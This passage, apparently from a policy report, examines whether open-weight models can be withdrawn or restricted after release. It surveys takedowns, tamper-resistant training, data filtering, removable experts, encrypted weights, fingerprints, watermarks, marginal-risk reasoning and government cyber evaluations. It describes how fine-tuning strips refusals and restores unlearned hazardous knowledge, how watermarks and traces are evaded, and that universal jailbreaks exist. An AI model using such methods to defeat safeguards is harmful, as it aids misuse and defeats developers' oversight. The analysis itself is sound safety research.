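*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced licences from training datasets through models to finished applications on Hugging Face and GitHub. Of 232,270 such chains, 91,067 (39%) began with an unknown licence and ended with a definite licence label, so someone along the way had added terms with no evident basis. In other chains, licences that imposed obligations became permissive. These figures cover dataset licences as well as restrictions on models, so they do not measure how often a ban on harmful use disappears. But a developer relying on labels to carry such a ban would face the same problem. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that rights holders add stronger protection, such as a contract or a download page that grants access only to approved users.

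If Google cancelled the Gemma licence, a small company using a third-generation derivative labelled "Apache 2.0" would have no reason to think the news concerned it. Google might still have a legal claim, because the person who attached the label could not give away rights they did not have, but it would first have to find the company. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes how this gets harder as each round of downloading, modifying and uploading makes it less clear who made a model and who is responsible for it. The paper adds that a derivative might fail a safety test that the original passed, and that nobody has to repeat the test before people use the derivative.

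### Asking others to remove it

Download sites can also remove derivatives, if they can identify them. GitHub took down 403 repositories in response to a single request in the LLaMA complaint, which is an encouraging precedent. But Meta could claim that those copies were unauthorised because it had never released LLaMA to the public. A developer that releases its model under the Apache licence gives everyone permission to copy it, so it would struggle to claim infringement and would have to ask the site to act under the site's own rules.

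Hugging Face sometimes removes models under its rules, though not consistently. It took down several that generated songs in the voice of China's president, Xi Jinping, and one of its co-founders said that impersonating people without their consent broke its terms of service. It left up models that did much the same with Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. A developer who asked the site to remove its own model for safety reasons might get a quicker and more consistent response, but would be relying on the site's goodwill.

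A model removed from one site may be reposted on another. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, announced a ban on models that imitate real people and gave uploaders a short time before it deleted them. 404 Media found that users organised an archive in that time and moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. A developer planning a withdrawal would do better to get the main sites to agree privately to remove the model on the same day, though this would be hard to keep secret if many sites were involved.

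The developer can next ask companies that serve the model over the internet to stop, which is especially useful if the model is too large to run on ordinary computers. But the developer first has to find those companies. OctoAI's name for WizardLM-2 did not include "WizardLM", so anyone searching for the model by name could have missed it. A customer can also rent processors from a cloud company and load the weights privately, and the cloud company may never learn which model is running.

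A developer can only ask these companies to stop. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) thinks governments can still reduce the risks after publication by applying controls at the right chokepoints. According to Lawfare, the US is reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

The remaining option is to publish a safer successor and hope that people move to it. This can reach even private holders whom no website or host can cut off, provided they want the new model, and most users will if it is better at their work. But a better model may also be better at things the developer is worried about. When Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3, it kept the same base model and trained it further, mainly to improve its programming. Z.ai reports on the *GLM-5.3* download page that the new model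 scored 50% higher on the company's own coding test, and that its hacking ability also developed faster than the company expected. In ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks that involve attacking vulnerable software, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 105 within two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2.

Someone who wants to use a model for crime will pick whichever version is most useful, so a safer successor that refuses more requests gives them a reason to keep the old files.

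### Could Z.ai withdraw GLM-5.3?

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published after a delay, is a good test of these remedies because it is so large. It has 753 billion weights, most of them stored in one byte each, so the download is about 750 gigabytes. Holding the weights in memory takes ten processors with 80 gigabytes each, and the model needs extra memory while it runs. Few people have that hardware at home. But the files fit on a single one-terabyte drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can copy them in under two hours.

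Suppose Z.ai learned of a serious danger and decided to withdraw GLM-5.3. It would delete its own download page and close its own service. It would then ask Hugging Face to remove the 40 derivatives listed on the site: 37 compressed versions and 3 fine-tuned ones. Z.ai would have to search for any derivatives that the site hasn't linked to the original. Finally, it would ask every company serving the model to stop. The table shows what would happen to different users if everyone it asked agreed.

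| User | How the user runs GLM-5.3 | Result of the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| A student or casual wrongdoer | Through a hosting company's website or programming interface | Loses the model, and probably switches to another |
| An enthusiast with expensive computers | A compressed copy at home | Can keep running it, but may have trouble finding another copy if the files are lost |
| A small software company | Its own copy on rented processors | Can continue unless the cloud company finds and blocks it, though its lawyers may tell it to stop |
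| A criminal group or state agency with money | A saved copy on its own machines | Carries on as before |

It is getting easier for enthusiasts to run large models on their own hardware. At 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.3 would shrink to about 380 gigabytes and fit on five 80-gigabyte processors. Meta's Muse Spark Open has slightly more weights and already runs on two high-end desktop computers. Hosting companies are therefore a strong point of control for a model of this size today, but they will become a weaker one as hardware or compression improves.

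Hugging Face counted 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 over one month. Even if only one in a thousand left a complete copy with a separate owner, about 410 owners would have the model, and Z.ai would have no list of them.

Losing the hosts makes little difference to someone with a copy of the model and the money to rent processors. Sixteen processors would cost about $35,000 a month at an assumed price of $3 an hour each. An organised fraud ring could afford that, and a government could do so easily. Either could also buy the machines and avoid the cloud.

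Delisting could still prevent much harm if most of the danger came from large numbers of unskilled people, for instance because GLM-5.3 made a common scam much easier. Many of them would give up or switch to a model with better safeguards, and those who looked for a surviving copy would also need somewhere to run it. Delisting would help far less against a danger that needs only one capable attacker, such as a break-in at a power company. In that case, the hosts' cooperation might even weaken the defence slightly, because a security team that used GLM-5.3 through a host to look for weaknesses would lose access as soon as the host removed it, while the attacker would still have a copy.

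## Can limits be built into the weights?

A developer cannot reach a private copy of a model, so any limit on that copy has to be in the file. Researchers have tried to build in such limits for three purposes. Most of the work is meant to prevent misuse by making a model useless for certain harmful tasks, whoever runs it. Other work is meant to make copies traceable, so that an investigator can tell which model wrote a text or which original a derivative came from. A smaller body of work is about disabling copies, which would amount to a recall.

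Most released models are trained to refuse some requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove this restriction with little effort. Researchers who want to prevent misuse therefore look for tamper-resistant safeguards, which survive further training or editing. They don't expect complete resistance. Casper and colleagues, who reviewed the field, accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A defence can only increase the work required, and it must do so without ruining the model for everyone else.

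Most of the studies below measure dangerous knowledge with a test called WMDP, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The questions cover expert knowledge close to weapons work, not the dangerous instructions themselves. A model can also beat guessing without that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. A low score is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that a model is safe.

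### Unlearning

Developers use unlearning to try to remove knowledge from a trained model. In a common version called RMU, the developer runs dangerous and ordinary text through the model, then adjusts the weights so that the dangerous text produces scrambled activity inside the model while the ordinary text produces the same activity as before.

RMU, a method for removing hazardous knowledge from a model, works well until somebody trains the model again. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied it to Llama-3-8B, Meta's model with 8 billion weights. The model's biology score fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, while its general knowledge barely declined. The team then attacked the model with 26 kinds of fine-tuning, which brought the biology score back up to 64.9% on average.

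The knowledge can also return by accident. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied the unlearning method RMU to a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, then gave it ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens (words or parts of words). The biology score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. A law firm that fine-tuned an "unlearned" model on its contracts could restore dangerous knowledge without realizing it. Tse and colleagues conclude that unlearning hides hazardous knowledge rather than removing it.

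### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a sturdier method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in which the developer attacks its own model during training and adjusts the weights until the attacks stop working. For dangerous knowledge, it goes like this:

1. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, which need not be tamper-resistant.
2. It makes a temporary copy and fine-tunes the copy on dangerous material for 64 steps, as an attacker would. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights.)
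3. It measures how confidently the attacked copy predicts dangerous text.
4. It changes the original weights so that the same attack would leave the copy less confident, while keeping performance on ordinary text as close as possible to what it was.
5. It repeats this 750 times with varying attacks.

Training minimises *a* × *D* + *b* × *R*, where *D* is the attacked copy's average confidence on dangerous text and *R* measures the damage to ordinary ability. For biology the team set *a* to 4 and *b* to 1, so resistance counted for more. When the team replaced *D* with a reward for making the attacker's errors as large as possible, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding uncertainty, as *D* does, eventually disrupted the simulated attack from beginning to end.

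On average, the TAR model held up well against the 26 attacks. It scored 35.2% in biology afterwards, compared with 64.9% for RMU, and stayed within four points of guessing in chemistry and hacking. But its general knowledge score fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three subjects, a large loss for a developer competing on benchmark scores. TAR was also much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

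The original paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024) found that this overstated the defence's durability. They ran three of the TAR team's own attacks on the team's published model, five times each, changing only the random element in the training. The published figures fell within the range they observed, so the TAR team had reported its results accurately. But the most successful run of each attack brought the biology score above 60%, close to that of the undefended model.

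Average results are a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, because the attacker needs only one success. If an attack worked one time in five, someone who ran it ten times would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. In the revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

Qi and colleagues also found damage that the original tests had missed. The model's score on a set of school mathematics problems dropped from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often produced nonsense when asked harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also became more willing to help with other kinds of harm. The share of requests it answered in one harmful set rose from 4.3% to 18.8%, perhaps because the new training had partly erased its earlier tendency to refuse.

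Qi and colleagues accept that such methods may make tampering harder for some attackers. They would like developers to describe safeguards the way manufacturers rate safes. One common rating certifies only that a safe will resist an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes. Similarly measured, the best tamper resistance that outside testers have confirmed lasts several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues.

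### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea that a model cannot be made to recall what it never learned. They removed text about dangerous biology from the training data before training began.

Their filter first searched every document for suspicious terms, using a list that another AI model had compiled from biology papers. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier could then screen the rest. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

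The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models scored about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge, common sense and reading. On the harder form of the biology test, which doesn't present the options side by side, they did no better than chance. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of deliberate fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of threat-related biology, more than ten times what the team's other defences withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text also did not restore the knowledge.

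This is the strongest result for any defence discussed here, but an attack of this size costs only about $100. Each run took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, assuming a price of $3 an hour for each processor. Larger models would cost more to attack, and a determined group could train for well over 10,000 steps. The attacker also needs suitable text to train on, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether finding that text is much of an obstacle.

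Another, simpler way to defeat filtering is to supply the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and put a paper abstract containing the answer into each prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about biology that was absent from their training data. A second defence, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. It stopped models from using the supplied facts but, unlike filtering, did not survive fine-tuning. When the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the facts, no defence or combination of defences worked.

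O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can read it themselves, so a model that needs the paper helps them less. That seems right when the hard part is obtaining a fact, but it is less reassuring when the hard part is understanding twenty papers and working out how they fit together, which a good model does quickly. However, Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at finding answers online, so a model ignorant of biology may also search badly. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

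Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. According to Casper and colleagues, it works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and poorly for simple tendencies such as toxic language or for very narrow topics. They cite a failed attempt on gpt-oss. Hacking is particularly hard to handle this way because attackers and defenders use much the same knowledge, and a model good at programming will pick up much of it anyway, as GLM-5.3 did.

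A developer also has to filter the training data before it trains the model. If it later finds a gap in the filter, the thorough fix is to retrain the model. Retraining gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million processor-hours to train, would cost about $6 million at the same hourly price.

### Putting dangerous abilities in a removable part

Filtering takes knowledge away from vaccine researchers as well as criminals. Several teams have therefore tried to train models that hold dangerous knowledge in a separate part. The developer would remove that part from the version it publishes and keep the full version for approved users.

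*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method for building limits into the weights from the start of training. GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. When the training text is about virology, for example, the virology module is active and always learns from it, while the main part of the model learns from it only some of the time. The modules for other subjects stay off. Deleting the virology module afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology.

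The tests of GRAM covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language that stood in for a company's private code. In a model with 800 million weights, GRAM did about as well as filtering, and it took one training run to produce five versions of the model, where filtering would have taken five. GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels, which a lot of real data also lacks. In that case, the filtered models were as good at the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model is after 85% of its training, while the GRAM models were only as good as one after 60%.

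An ordinary model 60% of the way through training has already learned a lot, so "removed" overstates the result at this size. The trend is favourable, since the gap between full and restricted models grew as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion weights. But Roland and colleagues used a mild attack, with about half a million tokens compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect a stronger one to recover part of the knowledge. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

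Keeping biology knowledge out of the public version can also weaken the full version. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which used a related method, strict separation kept even the full version from becoming very capable in biology, so approved researchers would have gained little from it. Looser separation largely fixed this but left more biology knowledge in the public version.

Jin and colleagues, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, start from a finished model, which is more convenient for a developer that already has one. Their method, REX, works on "mixture-of-experts" models, which contain many small networks called experts and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. REX compares how often the router picks each expert for dangerous text and for general text, and copies the experts whose use increases most on dangerous text. It then trains the copies only on dangerous text and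 the originals only on general text, and trains the router to send each kind of text to the matching experts. Finally, the developer deletes the copies and applies a little unlearning to what remains.

On a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion weights, deleting the copies lowered the biology score by 48.4 points and changed the general knowledge score by less than 3 points. REX also worked on two other models, including one from Google's Gemma 4 family. The REX model's biology score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8% after the same 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning that undid RMU.

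That last figure may not apply to fine-tuning by outsiders. In the procedure Jin and colleagues describe, the developer does the further training with the removable experts still attached, so that they can absorb dangerous knowledge, and removes them again at the end. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so their own fine-tuning might bring back more of that knowledge, and deliberate training on dangerous material probably would.

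A removable part also gives a developer something new to guard. The withheld experts are a fairly small file, and if it leaked, anyone with a copy of the public model could combine the two to get the full version.

### Could a developer switch copies off?

The methods described so far limit what a model can do from the day of release. They would not help a developer that discovered a new danger a month later. The developer could restrict copies already released only if they depended on something it could take away.

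Suppose Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 in encrypted form, with a program that had to fetch a fresh key every week. To withdraw the model, Z.ai would stop issuing keys, and everyone using the program as intended would lose access within days. But a computer has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, and the owner of an ordinary computer can read what is in its memory. Anyone who saved the decrypted weights would have a normal 750-gigabyte model that works without a key, because only the surrounding program requires one. If that person uploaded the file, anyone could download the model and use it without Z.ai's permission.

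Training a model to stop working after a certain date would not solve the problem. Stopping would be a learned behaviour, like refusing, and further training could probably remove it.

The remaining option is to make sure that users can never read the weights. Casper and colleagues discuss three ways to do this:

- **Hardware locking** ties a model to particular secure chips, which check that they are allowed to run it. Users would need specialised equipment, and poorer developers might not be able to afford it. Casper and colleagues think it could help only in niche uses.
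- **Homomorphic encryption** is a way of calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer could publish an encrypted model and keep for itself the ability to encrypt questions for it, so that nobody could use the model without the developer's service. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights. The larger gpt-oss model has more than a thousand times as many.
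- **Split deployment** gives users most of the model and keeps some layers on the developer's server. For a chatbot, the two halves have to exchange data for every token, which is slow. Attackers can also reconstruct a small missing part quite easily, and researchers don't yet know how much a developer would have to hold back to prevent this.

Any of these could in principle let a developer end access, because the user cannot run the whole model independently. Casper and colleagues don't count them as open-weight releases for the same reason. Hospitals and companies would depend on the developer's permission again, and researchers could no longer inspect the weights. Casper and colleagues discuss these methods as possible steps toward a full release, which would end the developer's power to disable copies.

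### Tracing copies

Tracing copies would help a developer that is trying to withdraw a model, though it doesn't stop anyone from using a copy. The developer could find companies that serve the model under another name, as OctoAI did with WizardLM-2, or warn the makers of derivatives that have lost their original labels.

A developer can plant a fingerprint in a model by fine-tuning it on secret pairs of prompts and replies, so that an odd phrase produces a particular answer. To check whether a suspicious service is running the model, the developer can send it the phrase and look for that answer, without needing access to the weights. According to *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of these techniques, a host can filter out the telltale replies, and the fingerprint may fade when people fine-tune the model, merge it with another, or train a new model on its answers.

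Some marks identify individual users. A developer that shares a model with a limited group could give each member a slightly different copy, so that a leaked file could be traced to whoever leaked it. Meta could have done this when it gave the first LLaMA to approved researchers, though identifying the leaker would not have recovered the files. *CLMTracing* (2025) tested marks of this type in models that write code. After further training, the mark still worked half of the time in the worst case. Such marks are of little use for an anonymous public download, where everyone gets the same file.

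A text watermark makes a model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that readers don't notice but a detector can find. With a closed model, the program that serves it can add the pattern. People who run open weights can leave that program out, so the developer has to train the pattern into the weights, where it fades with further training. *OpenMarkX* (2025) developed a comparatively durable version. Its detector recognised 70% of marked texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500 steps, while wrongly flagging 5% of other texts. The best rival methods recognised 48% and 23%. *OpenStamp* (2026) found the same kind of decline in every watermark it tested on Llama-2-7B.

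These error rates would be a serious problem in practice. If a website checked 1,000 posts, 100 of them from a marked model that someone had fine-tuned for 1,500 steps, the detector would catch 37 of those 100 and wrongly flag 45 of the other 900, so more than half of the flagged posts would be false positives.

A model can also be traced without planting anything in it, by comparing its weights with those of a suspected parent. Casper and colleagues report that checking one pair of models takes little computation. Mapping all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons, and the methods work poorly on models that have several parents or whose makers deliberately hide where they came from. They also could not detect a private copy on a criminal's own machine. Still, this may be the most practical kind of tracing for a withdrawal, because most people who make derivatives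 have no reason to disguise them, and a developer that wants to send out a warning mainly needs to find those people.

### What developers report using

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, in anything from a sentence to a dedicated section, although some of these passages were about later training, not filtering the main data. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or any method of tracing copies. Only OpenAI reported testing what happens when someone fine-tunes its model, gpt-oss, for harm. The other developers may have done more than they reported, and some may have changed their practice since.

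Casper and colleagues think that private companies have little incentive to develop these safeguards, and the results above suggest why. A developer that used TAR would publish a weaker model, and one that filtered its data would have to decide what to leave out before it knew how the model would turn out. Customers would see the lower scores immediately, while most of the benefit would go to people who never use the model.

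## Does open release add risk when similar models are already available?

A developer that cannot recall its model or lock the weights can still argue that publishing does little harm, because people can already download something just as dangerous. Suppose a start-up finishes a model in December 2026 that hacks as well as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, and is no better at anything else dangerous. A criminal would use Kimi instead if the start-up kept its weights private, or if it published them and could somehow delete every copy later. Withholding the model would deprive honest users of it and protect nobody, so the start-up's inability to recall it would hardly matter.

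The argument is sound if four conditions hold. The available model must match the new one in every dangerous ability, not only on average. Attackers must know about it and be able to run it about as cheaply. The available model's safeguards must be no harder to get around than the new one's. It must also stay available, which the start-up can count on with Kimi K3.1 Pro because Moonshot has no way to recall it.

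The dispute is about what researchers call marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what would exist without it. Estimating marginal risk requires a baseline for comparison. Two people can agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about its marginal risk because one compares it with a world without AI and the other with models already available for download.

### Measuring the added risk

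Kapoor and colleagues adapted a method from computer security to assess the marginal risk of open models. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker works differently from a government agency.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens already, without open models.
3. Establish what already protects people from it, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
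4. Look for evidence that open models add to the existing harm or get past the existing defences.
5. Work out how easily defenders could respond, including by using open models themselves.
6. State the assumptions, for example about how quickly models will become cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps, on subjects including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. That didn't make the studies wrong, but they could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk. In biology, for example, open language models could give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but so could the internet. Two experiments had found that language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for an attack, compared with internet access alone.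 (Both date from early 2024 or before, and the models were far weaker than today's.)

They also assessed two cases themselves. They rated the marginal risk of open models as low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, because attackers had long had other tools for this and defenders could run the same searches on their own systems, which they could access more easily than attackers could. They rated the marginal risk as considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop takes skill, whereas anyone could use an open image model that somebody else had fine-tuned on photographs of a particular person, and many such models ran on a phone or laptop.

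The low rating for security flaws is probably out of date. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence in 2024 that criminals had used open models this way, and they assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Models can now write working attacks by themselves. The method is still sound, because its sixth step requires people to write down assumptions that later events might overturn. But a developer who relied on the old rating to release a model could not withdraw it when the assumption failed.

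Kapoor and colleagues warned that their framework covers only known threats and does not weigh risks against benefits. A developer could therefore complete all six steps, show that its model does not increase any known risk, and still have reason to worry about releasing it.

### One release, four baselines

How much risk the release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The table compares the release with four alternatives.

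| Baseline | What attackers would have without GLM-5.3 | What the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Ordinary hacking tools and their own skill | A great deal, since the model can build working attacks by itself |
| Existing open models | GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 | A substantial amount, since GLM-5.3 completed more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2 |
| Closed models with safeguards | Services that filter requests and ban abusers | A lot if those safeguards work, little if attackers can easily get past them |
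| A rival's expected release | Nothing comparable until Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November | Roughly two or three months of earlier access |

Comparing a model with having no AI makes every strong release look dangerous, even one that adds no risk. Existing open models are the fairest baseline for judging the start-up's argument, and OpenAI made this comparison before it published gpt-oss. The answer still depends on the test. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns flaws into attacks. A developer in Z.ai's position could choose whichever result made its model look less novel.

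Benchmark scores also don't reflect what hardware a model needs. Hardly anyone can run Moonshot's Kimi K3 at home, while the smaller gpt-oss model fits on many laptops. If somebody published a laptop-sized model with Kimi K3's hacking ability, a comparison of scores would show no added risk, but far more people could run it without a hosting company that might notice them.

A rival's expected release is the most convenient baseline for a developer that wants to publish, but it is also the least certain. Moonshot released a strong successor in November, but nobody could have been sure in August that it would. *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought a change in China's rules might be imminent. If Beijing had stopped Moonshot from publishing, GLM-5.3 would have given attackers much more than a few months' head start.

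### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, the UK's AISI measured how far open models lag in hacking ability. It chose GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, and DeepSeek V4-Pro as candidates for the most capable open model.

AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. A technically trained person with little security experience could solve 18 of them, while eight required an expert with more than ten years of such experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

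AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest closed models on narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
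| Result on The Last Ones | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Estimated cost of a full network run | $46, against about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $1.19, against about $85 |
| Cost per narrow task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

AISI concluded that leading open models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

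Cost matters as much as the lag. At the advertised prices, $1,000 would pay for 11 full network runs with Opus 4.5 or about 840 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro would get less far in each run, but that might be enough against a badly protected target. So a cheap model can add risk even when a more expensive one with the same ability is already available, because attackers can try many more targets for the same money.

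AISI notes that it did not tune the open models for best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has only a few networks and because a model that stalls halfway may lack hacking skill or may have lost track of a long plan. The tests covered only hacking, so the finding that open models are 4 to 7 months behind may not apply to biology.

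Other testers reached similar results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 to be as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, from February. But CAISI (2026) judged its overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a general lag of about six months. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also placed the model near Opus 4.6, but found it less reliable. GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages of Irregular's long attack scenarios but never finished one.

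In July it was unclear whether open models could keep up with the latest closed ones. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made an unusually large jump in April. AISI reported that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three.

UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together, days before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was well behind the best American models. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. The testers also gave the models 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The best models ran their own code on the target for an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none.

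Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten runs, while the most capable closed models succeeded in six or seven. An attacker who can start again after each failure would therefore need about ten runs with Kimi K3 for one success, and fewer than two with the best closed models. The extra runs would take more money and time, but the difference is smaller than the average scores suggest.

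The gap in ability did not last long. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model had matched Mythos 5, a closed model Anthropic released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot had published the weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reported that a successful run cost about $42. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI thinks the lag between open and closed models has broadly held since July, while the models anyone can download have become more capable.

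Given these results, a developer that publishes a model weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro can truthfully tell critics that attackers already have something better, at least for hacking. But publishing a model as strong as the best closed ones would give attackers an ability they would otherwise have to wait months to download.

A delay before an open model matches a closed one is useful if defenders take advantage of it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 had a comparable ability to build attacks about five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest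 in the case for closed models. Finding so many flaws first is a substantial advantage for defenders, though each flaw still does harm until somebody fixes it.

### Similar ability with weaker safeguards

Whether closed models belong in the baseline depends on how often they will actually help an attacker who buys access. If GPT-5.5 would reliably help with an attack, an open model that does slightly worse may add little risk.

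SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind in ability. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks, and none of the biology tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said that the most capable models are not necessarily the riskiest.

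To measure ability, AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models in their Kimi K3 study with the surrounding safeguards switched off. Attackers have access only to the public versions of those models, which came with safeguards, while Kimi K3 helped with attacks as released.

Safeguards on closed models also fail. The Next Web reports that the research nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have used AI models, mostly closed ones, to plan attacks. If attackers can already get what they want from a poorly guarded closed model, an equally capable open model adds less risk than SaferAI's comparison suggests.

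The developer of a closed model can repair its safeguards after release, as Anthropic did after researchers got past Fable 5's in June. An open model with the same ability, published that month, might have seemed to add almost no risk compared with the flawed Fable 5. By July, the unchanged open model would have seemed to add much more. An open model's marginal risk, measured against closed models, can therefore grow after release, and its developer can do nothing about it.

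### An illustration: an equal model arrives five months later

Suppose attackers can use a published model to do one unit of harm a month for two years, and its developer knows that a rival will publish an equal model in five months. If the developer publishes today, the total harm over the two years is 24 units. If it never publishes, attackers wait five months for the rival's model and do 19 units of harm with it in the remaining time. The release therefore adds 5 units, even though the model can never be recalled. Critics who blame the release for all 24 overstate its effect almost fivefold.

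The numbers are invented, and the assumptions favor the developer. If there is a 30% chance that the rival never publishes, the expected addition is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 24 = 10.7 units, more than double the 5 units added if the rival does publish.

The extra months also matter more because they come at the beginning, when defenders are least prepared. Suppose the harm a model could do starts at 10 units a month and falls by a tenth every month because defenders are using closed models to find and fix flaws. The total over two years is 92 units, and 41 of them come in the first five months, so a release that adds those months would add almost half of the harm, even though they make up only about a fifth of the time.

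The weakest assumption is that the rival's release date is fixed. Two developers might finish equal models in the same week, each expecting the other to publish. Each calculates that its own release adds no harm, so both publish, and attackers get the full two years. Both calculations were correct given what each developer expected of the other, so neither counts the 24 units of harm as its own. A release can also bring the rival's model forward, because competitors can build on published weights or train on their output, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5.

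### Safety frameworks that refer to rivals

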